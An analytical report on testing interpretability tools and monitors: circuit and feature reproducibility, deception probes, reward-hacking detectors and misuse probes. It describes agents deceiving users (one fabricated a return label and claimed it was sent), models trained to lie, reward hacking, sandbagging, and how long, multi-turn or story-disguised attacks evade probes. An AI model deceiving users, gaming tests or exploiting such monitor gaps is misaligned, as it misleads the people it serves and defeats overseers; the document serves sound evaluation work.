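When Mahale compared circuits of equal size, 27.5% of the discovered pairs disagreed on the full claim, compared with 42.3% of random pairs. The discovered circuits therefore carry some information about the model.

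The figure of 73.2% is also a poor estimate of how often two experts would disagree, because it gives every specification equal weight, while experts tend to favour a few. Social scientists have argued for years about this problem in *multiverse* analysis, their name for running every defensible version of an analysis. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports critics' complaint that most such studies never justify the alternatives they include. *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls* (2026) re-examined three well-known examples, keeping only versions that rest on assumptions someone is prepared to defend. One conclusion remained fragile, one apparent instability came from unjustified versions, and the verdict of fragility was reversed in the third case. Mahale's options all have a published precedent, but some combinations of them may not be sensible. The study is strong evidence that an analyst's settings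 can determine the answer, but weaker evidence of how often they do in practice.

### Could different circuits describe the same mechanism?

Defenders of circuit discovery can reply that two circuits may look different and still describe the same computation. The best evidence for this comes from *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, later sees A B C, and must produce D. The researchers varied only how common the tokens were and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. In the largest model, two circuits extracted from tokens of similar frequency shared on average only 38.5% of their combined connections.

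The circuits nevertheless performed the same function. In the four larger models, the connections found for most frequency groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Connections found for only one group helped performance on the other groups 81–97% as much as on that group. As a control, the researchers trained small networks to follow two rules that used different components, and their procedure correctly detected the difference. Their explanation is that the search method has to choose among interchangeable connections, and small differences in the data affect which ones it chooses.

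To check whether the same explanation could account for the GPT-2 results, Mahale compared which prompts each circuit answered correctly. Pairs of circuits agreed on 60% of prompts, but much of that agreement could be chance, because two unrelated circuits that are each right 70% of the time will agree on 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of prompts. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 meaning chance agreement and 1 meaning perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.015, so the circuits were not interchangeable.

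That answers the objection only in part. A third of Mahale's circuits had ten connections, and circuits of that size were right on only about 51% of prompts. Circuits that barely perform the task are better described as failed explanations than as rival ones. The largest circuits were right about 95% of the time, but kappa stayed below 0.05 for them too, so they tended to fail on different prompts. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly used one search method, and in all but the smallest model their circuits recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy. Together, the studies suggest that repeated runs of one good method may find equivalent circuits, but different methods often do not. A vendor who says two conflicting circuits are equivalent should have to show that each works on the other's data, and should then report only what they have in common.

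### Noise, or no unique answer?

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) separates two possible causes of disagreement. One is noise, which more data or a better method can reduce. The other is non-identifiability, where several explanations fit equally well and no amount of the same kind of data can rule out all but one.

Researchers measured how much circuits vary by drawing 100 new samples from each dataset and rerunning the whole analysis on each. They scored overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The average across three models and three tasks was 0.56. Changing the method's settings could reduce the overlap much further. On a task about comparing years, two versions of the method found circuits of 10 and 28 connections in a Llama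 model, with only three shared connections out of 35, a Jaccard index of 0.086. Circuits were also less stable in the larger models than in GPT-2 small, which is a bad sign for commercial models that are larger still.

Part of the noise can be removed. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) improves the formula for scoring connections. When the sample changed, the resulting circuits were at least as stable as before, and often more so. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that deletes examples at random, repeats the search many times, and keeps only the components that nearly every run selects. The method gives no answer for components on which the runs disagree. If each example has a 90% chance of deletion and a component must be selected in more than 95% of runs, the decision provably stays the same, at a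 stated level of confidence, after any five changes to the dataset. The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not changes to the search method, which were the larger problem in the Llama result.

Other disagreements reflect real differences within the model. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-2 small uses different circuits for differently worded versions of the same grammar task. The wordings fell into two groups with almost no overlap between their circuits. Averaging across wordings would hide this, so a vendor should report a separate result for each kind of prompt named in the intended use.

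Non-identifiability is harder to deal with. Suppose a network must output 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check for "first but not second" and "second but not first". A large network may contain the parts for both methods, and either set would reproduce its behaviour. *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis* describes earlier work showing that several circuits within a network can map inputs to outputs in the same way. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite an exhaustive search of toy networks in which multiple circuits and interpretations passed the field's usual tests at once. A vendor cannot assume that further interventions will rule out all but one explanation.

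### Do the same features return?

Retraining an SAE with a different random seed can also change which features it learns. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seed. They matched the features one to one and counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's (1 means identical). By this test, 42% of features were shared on Pythia-160m and 30% on the much larger Llama 3 8B. Some of the unshared features had convincing labels. One apparently responded to abbreviated country names in Supreme Court citations, but the second SAE had no close match for it.

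Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. The standard design had 81% stable features but reconstructed the activations less accurately. Longer training reduced the unstable share to about 8%, where it levelled off.

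The unstable features mostly responded to fragments of words or punctuation, and removing them had little effect on the model's predictions. That is reassuring about the average feature but less so about rare dangerous behaviour, because unstable features fired less often than stable ones. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features of different runs occupy much the same region of activation space but divide it differently. A claim about the whole region may therefore be reproducible even when a claim about a single feature is not. Recurrence is also a useful addition to null controls, because few features recurred on a GPT-2 with random weights, although the features' labels could still score well.

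Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, are more optimistic. They reached a consistency score of 0.80 with TopK SAEs on a language model. The score is an average similarity, not the share of features that recur. If 60% of features matched perfectly and the other 40% had a similarity of 0.5, the score would also be 0.80. They also adapt a theorem that gives conditions under which the features are unique, apart from their order and scale. Each activation must combine at most k features, the SAE must reconstruct it exactly, different combinations must produce different activations, and the data must cover enough combinations. For 16 features with three active at a time, the theorem's guarantee uses 3 × 560² = 940,800 examples, but in practice 50,000 examples gave a similarity of 0.97 to the true features. SAEs on real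 models do not reconstruct activations exactly, so a vendor cannot rely on the theorem's guarantee for them.

Scores for feature labels can be unstable too. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) relabelled and rescored the same features using new example passages. They calculated what share of the variation in scores came from lasting differences between features, treating anything below 0.5 as poor. For the most stable of their four measures, the share was 0.18 on one model and 0.07 on another. Average scores hardly changed between draws of passages, but the ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in the next only about as much as chance would predict. A vendor may therefore be able to reproduce its average score without reproducing its list of "most interpretable features".

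### An agreement study a buyer could commission

Suppose an agent has deleted a customer's files, and a vendor says its tool can show why. The buyer could first have the vendor repeat the analysis 100 times with the same settings on fresh samples of the data, and require the same answer at least 95 times. For circuits, Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest an average Jaccard index above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. If the tool fails this test, the buyer can skip the more expensive test.

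For reproducibility, 14 trained analysts would each investigate the incident without contact with the others.

| Fixed for everyone | Left to each analyst |
|---|---|
| The version of the model and of the tool | Random seeds |
| The pool of records | The sample drawn from the pool |
| The question and the permitted answers | The search method, metric and thresholds, within the range the vendor's manual allows |
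| The minimum accuracy an explanation must reach | The wording of test prompts and the way of corrupting them |

The permitted answers should lead to different actions, so that nobody can agree just by being vague. In this case, the answers could be that the agent misread an instruction, that training taught it a bad habit, that it treated the situation as a simulation, or that the evidence is inconclusive. The minimum accuracy excludes circuits that barely perform the task.

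The basic study uses 14 analysts because the pass mark is 80%. If only 80% of competent analysts would give the most common answer, the chance that all 14 give it is 0.8¹⁴, or about 4%, so a unanimous result is good evidence that the true share is higher. Five unanimous analysts would show only that the share is above about 55%, while showing that it is above 90% takes 29. A buyer who wants to allow one dissenter at the 80% pass mark needs 22 analysts and has to decide this before the study starts. If each analyst needs two days, the basic study takes 28 days of skilled work, which is reasonable for a release decision but excessive for debugging.

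Automated analysts would be cheaper. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) used AI agents to reanalyse ten published papers and found large differences in how robust the conclusions were. Each alternative analysis that overturned a conclusion had passed a separate validity check. But agents built on the same model probably share its tendencies, so 14 of them are not equivalent to 14 independent people. A grid of settings like Mahale's can't replace independent analysts either. *ForkSCOPE* cites a study of many human research teams in which the choices the organisers had identified explained only 2.6% of the variation in results, and 95.2% remained unexplained.

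The analysts should start from the records, not the vendor's finished explanation. In *From Input to Output* (2026), two researchers rated the same explanations of 40 SAE features and agreed closely on how plausible they were, with a kappa of 0.84. They agreed 70% of the time when classifying how a feature's activating inputs relate to its effect on the output. Agreement is much easier when analysts are given the same explanation, as these researchers were, than when each has to find one.

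If the analysts disagree, the vendor can narrow the claim to the part they all support and test it again with new analysts. Most probes do not need a panel of analysts, because their scores leave less to interpretation. The vendor can refit the probe ten times on different samples of its training data and count how many of the buyer's records change from flagged to unflagged. For an SAE feature, the vendor can train several SAEs from different seeds and check whether the feature appears again and fires on the same passages. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) recommends reporting this stability alongside reconstruction quality.

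## Testing whether the reading tracks the behaviour of concern

A tool can measure an internal signal accurately and consistently without revealing whether the model is deceiving anyone. To test a tool's clinical-style validity, an evaluator collects cases with and without the behaviour the buyer cares about, determines without the tool whether each case shows the behaviour, and compares those findings with the tool's readings. Determining this without the tool is the hardest step when the behaviour is hidden.

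*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers lack the examples they need to evaluate such detectors. It focuses on strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. Whether a false statement counts as strategic deception depends on what the model believes and wants, and researchers can rarely determine either from a transcript.

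### Labels from instructed lying

The easiest way to collect examples of deception is to instruct a model to deceive. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely copied method for doing this. A developer tells a model to pretend to be either an honest person or a deceptive one, then gives it the same unfinished statement as its answer in both cases, such as "The blue whale is the...". The developer then trains a probe to tell from the activations which instruction the model received. Because the answer is identical and stops before the fact is complete, the probe cannot rely on whether the statement is true. However, only the instruction differs, so the probe may learn to detect an instruction to deceive instead of deception.

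Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 such probes, varying the instruction, the facts, the layer and the tokens. The wording of the instruction explained 70.6% of the variation in performance on Google's Gemma 2 9B and 71.0% on Llama 3.3 70B, while the choice of facts explained less than 5% on either model. They conclude that the probes capture an intent to deceive, but the result could also mean that the probes respond to the instruction itself.

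They then tested the standard probe on ten datasets using AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random lie above a random honest answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The probe averaged 0.689. It reached 0.984 on a game in which the model was prompted to lie, but only 0.374, worse than guessing, on a dataset in which pressure leads the model to contradict facts it has learned. Probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A vendor who trains and tests a probe on parts of the same dataset can therefore report an almost perfect score, even though the probe may fail on other kinds of lie.

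Matching the instruction to the type of deception helped. Using the best of 23 specialised instructions for each dataset raised the average to 0.797, but the researchers picked those instructions after seeing the test results. A single probe chosen beforehand scored 0.721. The researchers recommend that organisations decide which kind of deception worries them and use a probe made for it.

Instructions can also produce false statements that are not lies. Smith and colleagues examine a test in which the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered with stage directions about its rigid posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When the researchers told it to stop role-playing, it almost always did. The benchmark would label its answer dishonest, so a detector that correctly recognised fiction would score lower. Probes trained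 on instructed lying also often wrongly flag harmless stories and role-play.

Sometimes the prompt seems to change what the model believes. When told that it was Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba, Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under most questioning, so it may be wrong to call its answer a lie. In an earlier version of another dataset, a user says that a correct answer would help to build a biological weapon and demands a single letter. Google's Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and immediately said that it was being obstructive. An automatic rule would label the wrong letter deceptive, even though the model disclosed it.

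### Two clues that can stand in for deception

A probe can score well by detecting something that usually accompanies a lie. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) isolates one such substitute in a simple game. A model receives a secret, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally but report the opposite to a rival. If a developer fits a "truth" probe only on conversations with allies, the secret and the expected answer match in every example, so the data cannot show which one the probe has learned. In conversations with rivals the two always differ, so a probe that has learned the expected answer will rank the secrets in reverse.

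Jayabahu trained a version of Gemma with rewards until it lied to every rival in a game. A probe fitted on allies alone scored an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth when tested on rivals, while one fitted on both groups scored 1.000 on the same activations. The truth could therefore still be read from the activations, although the first result might have suggested that it was hidden. The second probe also had about twice as many training examples. Because the prompt stated the secret outright, the game provides little evidence about beliefs that a model has to work out. It does show that the training examples must include cases in which the competing explanations predict different readings.

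A probe can also track wording instead of the behaviour of concern. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) uses Liars' Bench, a public collection of 72,863 lies and honest answers from four open models. In one part of the collection, a model denies knowing the answer to a dangerous question that it can answer. On Llama, checking only whether the reply denies knowledge, without looking at any activations, gives an AUROC of 0.916. A vendor could therefore report a similar score for a probe that detects only the phrase "I do not know".

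To remove differences in wording as a clue, the researchers kept only replies that consisted of exactly the same sentence. For Llama, this left 78 lies and 112 honest denials. On these replies, the main directions, built by comparing activations from deceptive and honest role-play, did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen, were borderline on Gemma, and in one case beat random directions on Mistral. Another direction, built by comparing questions the model could answer with questions nobody could, separated lies from honest denials on two models and narrowly on a third, but failed on the fourth.

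The study also tested six detectors at thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset. None caught half the lies on any model.

### Labels from trained misbehaviour

Researchers can train a model to misbehave instead of instructing it to. But a model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky isn't green. It may have come to believe the claim, or produce the words as a reflex. Smith and colleagues give the example of a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. It probably isn't trying to make Alice believe anything.

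In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of such models for the UK's AI Security Institute and found limited evidence that most held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding. One model had learned to treat every user as a woman and to deny knowing the user's gender. In new situations, it still assumed the user was a man 23% of the time.

The researchers therefore trained 13 models whose written reasoning showed the hidden belief while their answers contradicted it. They checked some of the beliefs indirectly, for example by requesting a translation in which the grammar depends on the user's gender. They compared detectors by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers not flagged. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 0.5.

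| Detector | Models told to lie | Models trained to lie |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed lying | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Probe that reads the model's answer to "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Classifier based on answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The first probe's AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75. Its scores still carried some information, but the threshold the researchers had set on ordinary requests no longer separated lies from honest answers.

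Training was only part of the cause of the decline. The first and third detectors also performed poorly when the researchers instructed ordinary models to hide a belief about the user's gender, so they already had trouble with this kind of lie. The "did you lie?" probe still scored 0.85 in this test, which suggests that training caused its decline.

A language model that read the written reasoning scored 0.82 on the trained models. The comparison favours that language model, because the researchers had kept only examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. Smith and colleagues explain that labels based on written reasoning are a more general problem, because any deception a model does not write down is labelled honest. Such labels cannot test a vendor's claim to detect deception that the reasoning omits, because every such detection would be counted as a false alarm.

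More encouragingly, across 31 open models, all four detectors tended to work better on the more capable ones, though only for instructed lies. The original study of probes trained on instructed lying reported that they caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate. However, Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens instead of each response's average. After they corrected it, the figure was 73.2%.

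### Labels from judges

The remaining approach is to let a model act freely and have people or another model judge the record. In *AgentDecept*, Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave nine models everyday tasks, such as returning a purchase, with obstacles or pressures along the way. Gemini 3.8 Flash judged each run three times, comparing what the agent told the user with the record of what it had seen and done. In one run, an agent that could not forward a return label wrote its own file, gave it the original name, and told the user it had sent the label.

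These labels are easier to defend than labels for intent, because the judge looks for a materially misleading report and does not count an honestly reported failure. But all three votes come from one model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, so they can share the same mistake, and that model was also one of the nine being judged. Its verdicts were usable for only 414 of the 477 runs by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the 63 left out may include the hardest cases.

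Zhang and colleagues also trained a probe to detect false claims and tested it on 37 deceptive and 295 other runs by Gemini. Its AUROC was 0.979, but at a 1% false positive rate it caught only seven of the 37 deceptive runs. At 2% it caught 21, and at 5% all of them. These false positive rates are per turn, and runs in the study averaged 16 turns. If turns were independent, a 1% rate would produce at least one false alarm in about 15% of honest runs of that length (1 − 0.99¹⁶).

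The researchers replayed the Gemini transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed that model's activations instead of Gemini's. The test therefore shows that the activations of a model reading a misleading report can help to identify it, but it cannot show whether Gemini represented its report as false.

Testing the tool on deception that nobody created for a test would give better evidence. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) proposes using Chinese models that give false answers on censored subjects, and tries probes on them. Evaluators can check the answers against the historical record, but they still need evidence that the models know the truth.

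### Goodfire's reward-hacking study

In its study of 17 September 2026, Goodfire found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs by three capable open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for AI agents. The company says that its probes, which detect the direction it found in synthetic code examples, generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that a monitor of the models' written reasoning misses.

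This design is a harder test than splitting one dataset in two, because quirks of the benchmarks cannot explain why a direction found in toy examples succeeds on long agent runs. The strength of the evidence depends on the labels, the comparison and the test sets.

Goodfire's examples of reward hacking include recognising that a task is an evaluation, reasoning about hidden tests, and copying a solution from memory. An engineer can check for copying by comparing the code with the published solution. An honest agent might have the other two thoughts before solving the task properly. Suppose 700 of 1,000 runs count as hacking, but in 400 of those the agent only speculates about the tests. A probe that detected talk of tests could score very well and still be of little use to a buyer who wants to stop agents from editing tests. The buyer should ask for separate figures for each behaviour.

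Almost any imperfect detector catches some cases that another misses. If a language model catches 70 of 100 hacks and a probe catches 60, including 15 that the language model missed, the probe is useful but still the weaker of the two. Running both also produces more false alarms than running one. A fair comparison would give each option the same number of flags and count the hacks it catches. It would use a capable model as the reasoning monitor, with a well-written prompt and access to the agent's actions. The evaluator also needs to know who decided that the 15 extra cases were hacks, and on what evidence.

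The comparison should also include simpler methods. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues published nine tasks in which a monitor has to learn something from a model's reasoning. On test data unlike the training data, probes often did better than language models, but so did simple classifiers that count words. The blog post *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* reports almost perfect probes on a small model, but simple checks of the output did just as well. A probe that beats a language model may therefore gain nothing from its access to the monitored model's internals.

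High rates of hacking also make false alarms hard to measure. At a 96% rate, 1,000 runs contain only 40 honest ones. Even if a probe flagged none of those 40, its true false positive rate could be as high as 7%. The best additional controls are honest attempts at the same tasks. If the extra honest runs came from easier tasks, the probe might be separating hard tasks from easy ones instead of detecting hacking.

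Goodfire's results are a good reason to try the probes on the buyer's own runs, where cheating is probably rarer and a larger share of flags would therefore be false.

### Obvious cases and obvious controls

A medical test can look excellent if researchers try it only on very ill patients and healthy volunteers, because this leaves out the mild cases and confusing conditions that doctors see in practice. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. Suppose a blood test detects 90% of advanced cancers but 50% of early ones. Its sensitivity is 90% in a study of only advanced cases, but 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 50%, or 58%, in a screening programme where four in five cancers are early. If the test also flags 2% of healthy people but 20% of those with a harmless inflammation, its false positive rate rises with the share of cancer-free people tested who have the inflammation.

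An easy test for a monitor that detects cheating compares an agent that writes out its plan to copy the answer key with one that sorts a list. The monitor will have more trouble with an agent that quietly adds an exception for one test input, or with an honest agent that repairs a faulty test. A vendor who tests only the easy cases may have measured how well the monitor detects talk about cheating rather than cheating itself.

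A probe can have a much higher false positive rate on hard negatives, which are harmless cases that resemble the target. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect users who ask for help with cyberattacks. Cybersecurity experts wrote and labelled hard negatives such as questions about how a famous data breach happened. The probe they selected flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts but 6.7% of short hard negatives. If 1% of a company's prompts resemble the hard negatives, the probe's false positive rate will be about 0.8%. For a security firm where half of the prompts do, it will be about 3.7%.

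### What happened when conversations became longer

Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build a tool and the data it is later used on. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested for it by training most of their probes on short prompts and conversations of several turns, then testing them on prompts that could exceed a million tokens. In these long prompts, the harmful request came before, after or among large amounts of computer code. The tests also included jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The table gives error rates for four probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash acting as a classifier.

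| Test | Averaging probe | Attention probe | Attention probe trained on long prompts | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | 13.7% | 10.0% | 9.4% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.1% | 87.9% | 1.3% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 63.3% | 35.9% | 29.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks missed | 70.5% | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2.4% | 8.7% |
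| Attacks disguised as stories missed | 47.6% | 43.4% | 35.5% | 42.5% | 20.7% |
| Long harmless prompts flagged | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 8.2% | 3.3% | 4.9% | 11.5% | 19.7% |

The averaging probe failed on long prompts because the harmless tokens diluted the attack's score. Suppose every harmless token scores −1, every attack token scores +5, and the alarm goes off above 0. If 100 of 150 tokens belong to the attack, the average is +3. If the same 100 tokens are among 900,000 harmless ones, the average is about −0.999 and the alarm doesn't go off. An attention probe learns to give some tokens more weight than others, but in very long prompts the harmless text still outweighed the attack.

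Two changes reduced the share of long attacks missed. Training on long prompts cut it from 87.9% to 1.3%, but took 22 times the resources. The other change was to how the probe combines its scores. The selected probe computes a weighted average over every stretch of ten tokens and keeps the highest result, so harmless text elsewhere cannot dilute an attack. It missed 3.0% of long attacks, even though its training data contained no long prompts. Keeping the highest score can also cause false alarms, because a longer prompt offers more chances for a harmless passage to score highly. One design that kept the highest single-token scores missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of long harmless prompts.

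The selected probe missed about a quarter of the multi-turn attacks, in which the user starts innocently and becomes explicit only after several turns, even though its training data included similar attacks. It also missed over 40% of the attacks disguised as stories. A single accuracy figure would have hidden both weaknesses.

The researchers got a lower error by combining the two methods than by using either alone, though the margins of error were wide. The probe decided the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google has since drawn on these findings to put misuse probes into versions of Gemini that the public uses. However, the error rates in the table come from test sets, not live traffic. The thresholds also reflect Google's priorities, since the researchers gave false alarms on ordinary prompts ten times as much weight as missed attacks.

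This study is the best available example for vendors to follow in their own tests, but its success does not carry over to deception. An expert can usually tell from a prompt whether a user wants help with an attack, while labels for deception are far less certain.

### A sound test set

A buyer can combine these lessons in one test set. The examples below are for the programming monitor described earlier.

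| Part of the test | What to include | Weakness it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out behaviours | Runs in which the agent edits the tests, for a probe trained only on copied answer keys | The probe recognises one trick and not cheating in general |
| Realistic traffic | A random sample of the buyer's own records, including the longest ones | The probe works only on short or artificial examples |
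| Hard negatives | Honest repairs of faulty tests, research on reward hacking, and runs in which the agent rejects a shortcut | The probe detects the topic or the wording |
| Unseen models | The same recipe, with no new adjustments, on a model the vendor has not worked with | The vendor tuned the method to suit its demonstration |

*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) has a useful design for testing lie detectors. It fits a probe on one type of lie, then also scores it on up to three others, in which the model denies knowledge, chooses a wrong answer under pressure, or misdescribes itself. The vendor should name the held-out types before testing and report the results for each one separately.

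Reviewers need to label the whole random sample of realistic traffic, including the records the tool did not flag. If the sample contains too few cases of cheating, the evaluator can add runs from tasks that tempt an agent to cheat, but should report those results separately. AgentDecept pairs each task that puts the agent under pressure with a version that does not, which gives evaluators honest runs on nearly identical work.

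On three models, Al Zami and colleagues' role-play direction ranked lies better than ordinary probes trained on one dataset, but it failed on Qwen. A vendor who had tested only those three would have expected it to work on Qwen too. Refitting a probe for a new model or prompt can also go wrong unnoticed. In one of Jayabahu's tests, a refitted probe and an older one both scored perfectly on honest conversations, but on deceptive ones the older probe had an AUROC of 0.986 and the refitted one 0.080. Every refitted probe therefore needs a test on deceptive cases as well as honest ones. Readings can also weaken when a model is under pressure to avoid them, for instance because its developer uses them as training rewards.

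At least two people should label each record, using written criteria and without seeing the tool's reading. They will disagree about some records, and the evaluator should keep those in the test. Suppose a tool flags 80 of 100 clear cases of cheating and 5 of 20 disputed ones. Its sensitivity is 80% if the evaluator drops the disputed cases and 71% (85/120) if they all count as cheating. A vendor who reports both figures lets the buyer see how much the result depends on the labels.

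## Reporting error rates

Once reviewers have labelled a test set, the evaluator can count the malicious sessions that the monitor flagged or missed and the harmless ones it flagged or let pass. Vendors usually reduce these four counts to two percentages. For example, Goodfire reported in October 2026 that a monitor on the open model Kimi K3 caught 93% of malicious hacking sessions and flagged 5.5% of harmless ones. Hacking here means attacks on computer systems, not the reward hacking in the company's September study. A buyer cannot tell from the two percentages alone how many sessions the test included, how many separate tasks they came from, or what share of flags will be correct in the buyer's own traffic.

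### From error rates to the share of correct flags

Prevalence is the share of all sessions that are malicious. Call it p, the sensitivity s and the false positive rate f. Out of N sessions, pN are malicious and the monitor flags s·pN of them. The other (1 − p)N are harmless and it flags f·(1 − p)N of those. The positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged sessions that are malicious, is therefore

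PPV = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p)).

This is Bayes' rule applied to a flag. With Goodfire's two rates and a million sessions, it gives the following results.

| Malicious sessions | True flags | False flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 465,000 | 27,500 | 94% |
| 1 in 100 | 9,300 | 54,450 | 15% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 930 | 54,945 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 93 | 54,995 | 0.17% |

The monitor has the same sensitivity and false positive rate in every row. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, an engineer has to read about 60 flagged sessions to find one attack. To make half the flags correct at that prevalence without losing sensitivity, the vendor would have to cut the false positive rate from 5.5% to about 0.09%.

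Some behaviours are as common as in the top row. Goodfire found reward hacking in at least half the benchmark runs it studied, so most flags from a reward-hacking monitor with the same error rates would be correct there. Attacks by users are presumably much rarer, and a monitor may have to check many more transcripts to find them. Anthropic's recent investigation of cybersecurity incidents covered 481 million transcripts, according to Goodfire. A monitor that flagged 5.5% of them would produce about 26 million flags.

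The positive predictive value (PPV) a vendor reports is likely to be too high for ordinary use, because test sets contain far more true cases than real traffic does. Medical researchers correct for this by recalculating PPV at other prevalences. *ASD-FEAT* (2026), a study of autism screening from videos of infants, used groups in which 7.5% and 14.7% of the children were autistic, compared with about 3.2% of American children generally. At 3.2%, the PPV was 12–13%, so about seven in eight positive results would be false. *Predicting brain tumour enhancement from non-contrast MR imaging with artificial intelligence* (2025) includes a table of PPVs at different prevalences for one fixed threshold. The PPV is 97% at the test set's prevalence of 89%, and 28% at a prevalence of 10%. An interpretability vendor could produce such a table in minutes.

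*ASD-FEAT* also reports the positive likelihood ratio, s/f, which does not depend on prevalence. For the Kimi K3 monitor it is 0.93/0.055, or about 17, so a flag multiplies the odds that a session is malicious by 17. If the odds were 1 to 999 before the flag, they are about 1 to 59 after it.

Two other common figures can mislead when attacks are rare. If 1 in 1,000 sessions is an attack, the monitor classifies 94.5% of sessions correctly, but a monitor that never flagged anything would be right 99.9% of the time. Similarly, 99.99% of unflagged sessions are harmless, but so are 99.9% of all sessions.

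Buyers seldom know the prevalence in their own traffic. If q is the share of sessions that the monitor flags, they can try to estimate it from

p = (q − f) / (s − f).

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) concludes that AI reviewers are extremely useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, even though they cannot catch every case. That is plausible for common behaviours but not for rare ones. At a true prevalence of 1 in 1,000, the Kimi K3 monitor would flag 5.5875% of sessions. If the buyer entered a false positive rate of 5.4% instead of the true 5.5%, the formula would estimate the prevalence at about 2 in 1,000, twice the true figure. Entering 5.6% would give a negative estimate. A buyer should therefore calculate the PPV for a range of prevalences and plan staffing for the least favourable one.

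### Sending the flags to a second reviewer

Vendors can fairly reply that nobody intends to act on unreviewed flags. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* (2026) describes how Anthropic and Google DeepMind independently arrived at the same design, in which probes that need little compute screen all traffic and a language model that needs more examines only the flagged cases. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the bottom layer of a system, followed by a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, automated investigation and a human response.

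Suppose a second reviewer checks the flagged sessions and passes 90% of the malicious ones and 1% of the harmless ones on to a person. At a prevalence of 1 in 1,000, this leaves 837 of the 930 true flags and about 549 of the 54,945 false flags. The PPV rises from 1.7% to 60%, and the number of sessions that people must read falls from 55,875 to about 1,386. This improvement is the best argument for a monitor with a high false positive rate. However, the combined system catches 83.7% of attacks instead of 93%, because the reviewer rejects 93 true flags and never sees the 70 attacks that the monitor missed.

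The assumed second reviewer is better than those Hall and Thompson tested. They had language models read human-labelled records of AI agents. At a 5% false positive rate, the strongest models caught nearly all the reward hacking but only about 80% of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides its capabilities. If the second reviewer confirmed 80% of true flags and 5% of false ones, 744 true and 2,747 false flags would remain, for a PPV of 21%.

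Both calculations also assume independent errors, meaning that the reviewer is no more likely to misjudge a harmless session that the monitor flagged than any other harmless session. In practice, the same sessions tend to be difficult for both the monitor and the reviewer. Results from Kramár and colleagues allow an estimate of the effect. Gemini 2.5 Flash, acting as a reviewer, flagged 0.3% of ordinary short prompts and 14.1% of harmless prompts about cybersecurity. The selected probe flagged 0.7% and 6.7%, respectively.

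Suppose the probe screens a million harmless prompts, 1% of them about cybersecurity, and Gemini rechecks the ones the probe flags. There are about 7,600 of these, of which 670 are about cybersecurity. Gemini's false positive rate is 14.1% on cybersecurity prompts but averages 0.44% over all the prompts. Calculating separately for cybersecurity and other prompts leaves about 115 false flags, whereas applying the average rate to all 7,600 gives about 33. The estimate of 115 still assumes that the probe's and Gemini's errors are independent within each group.

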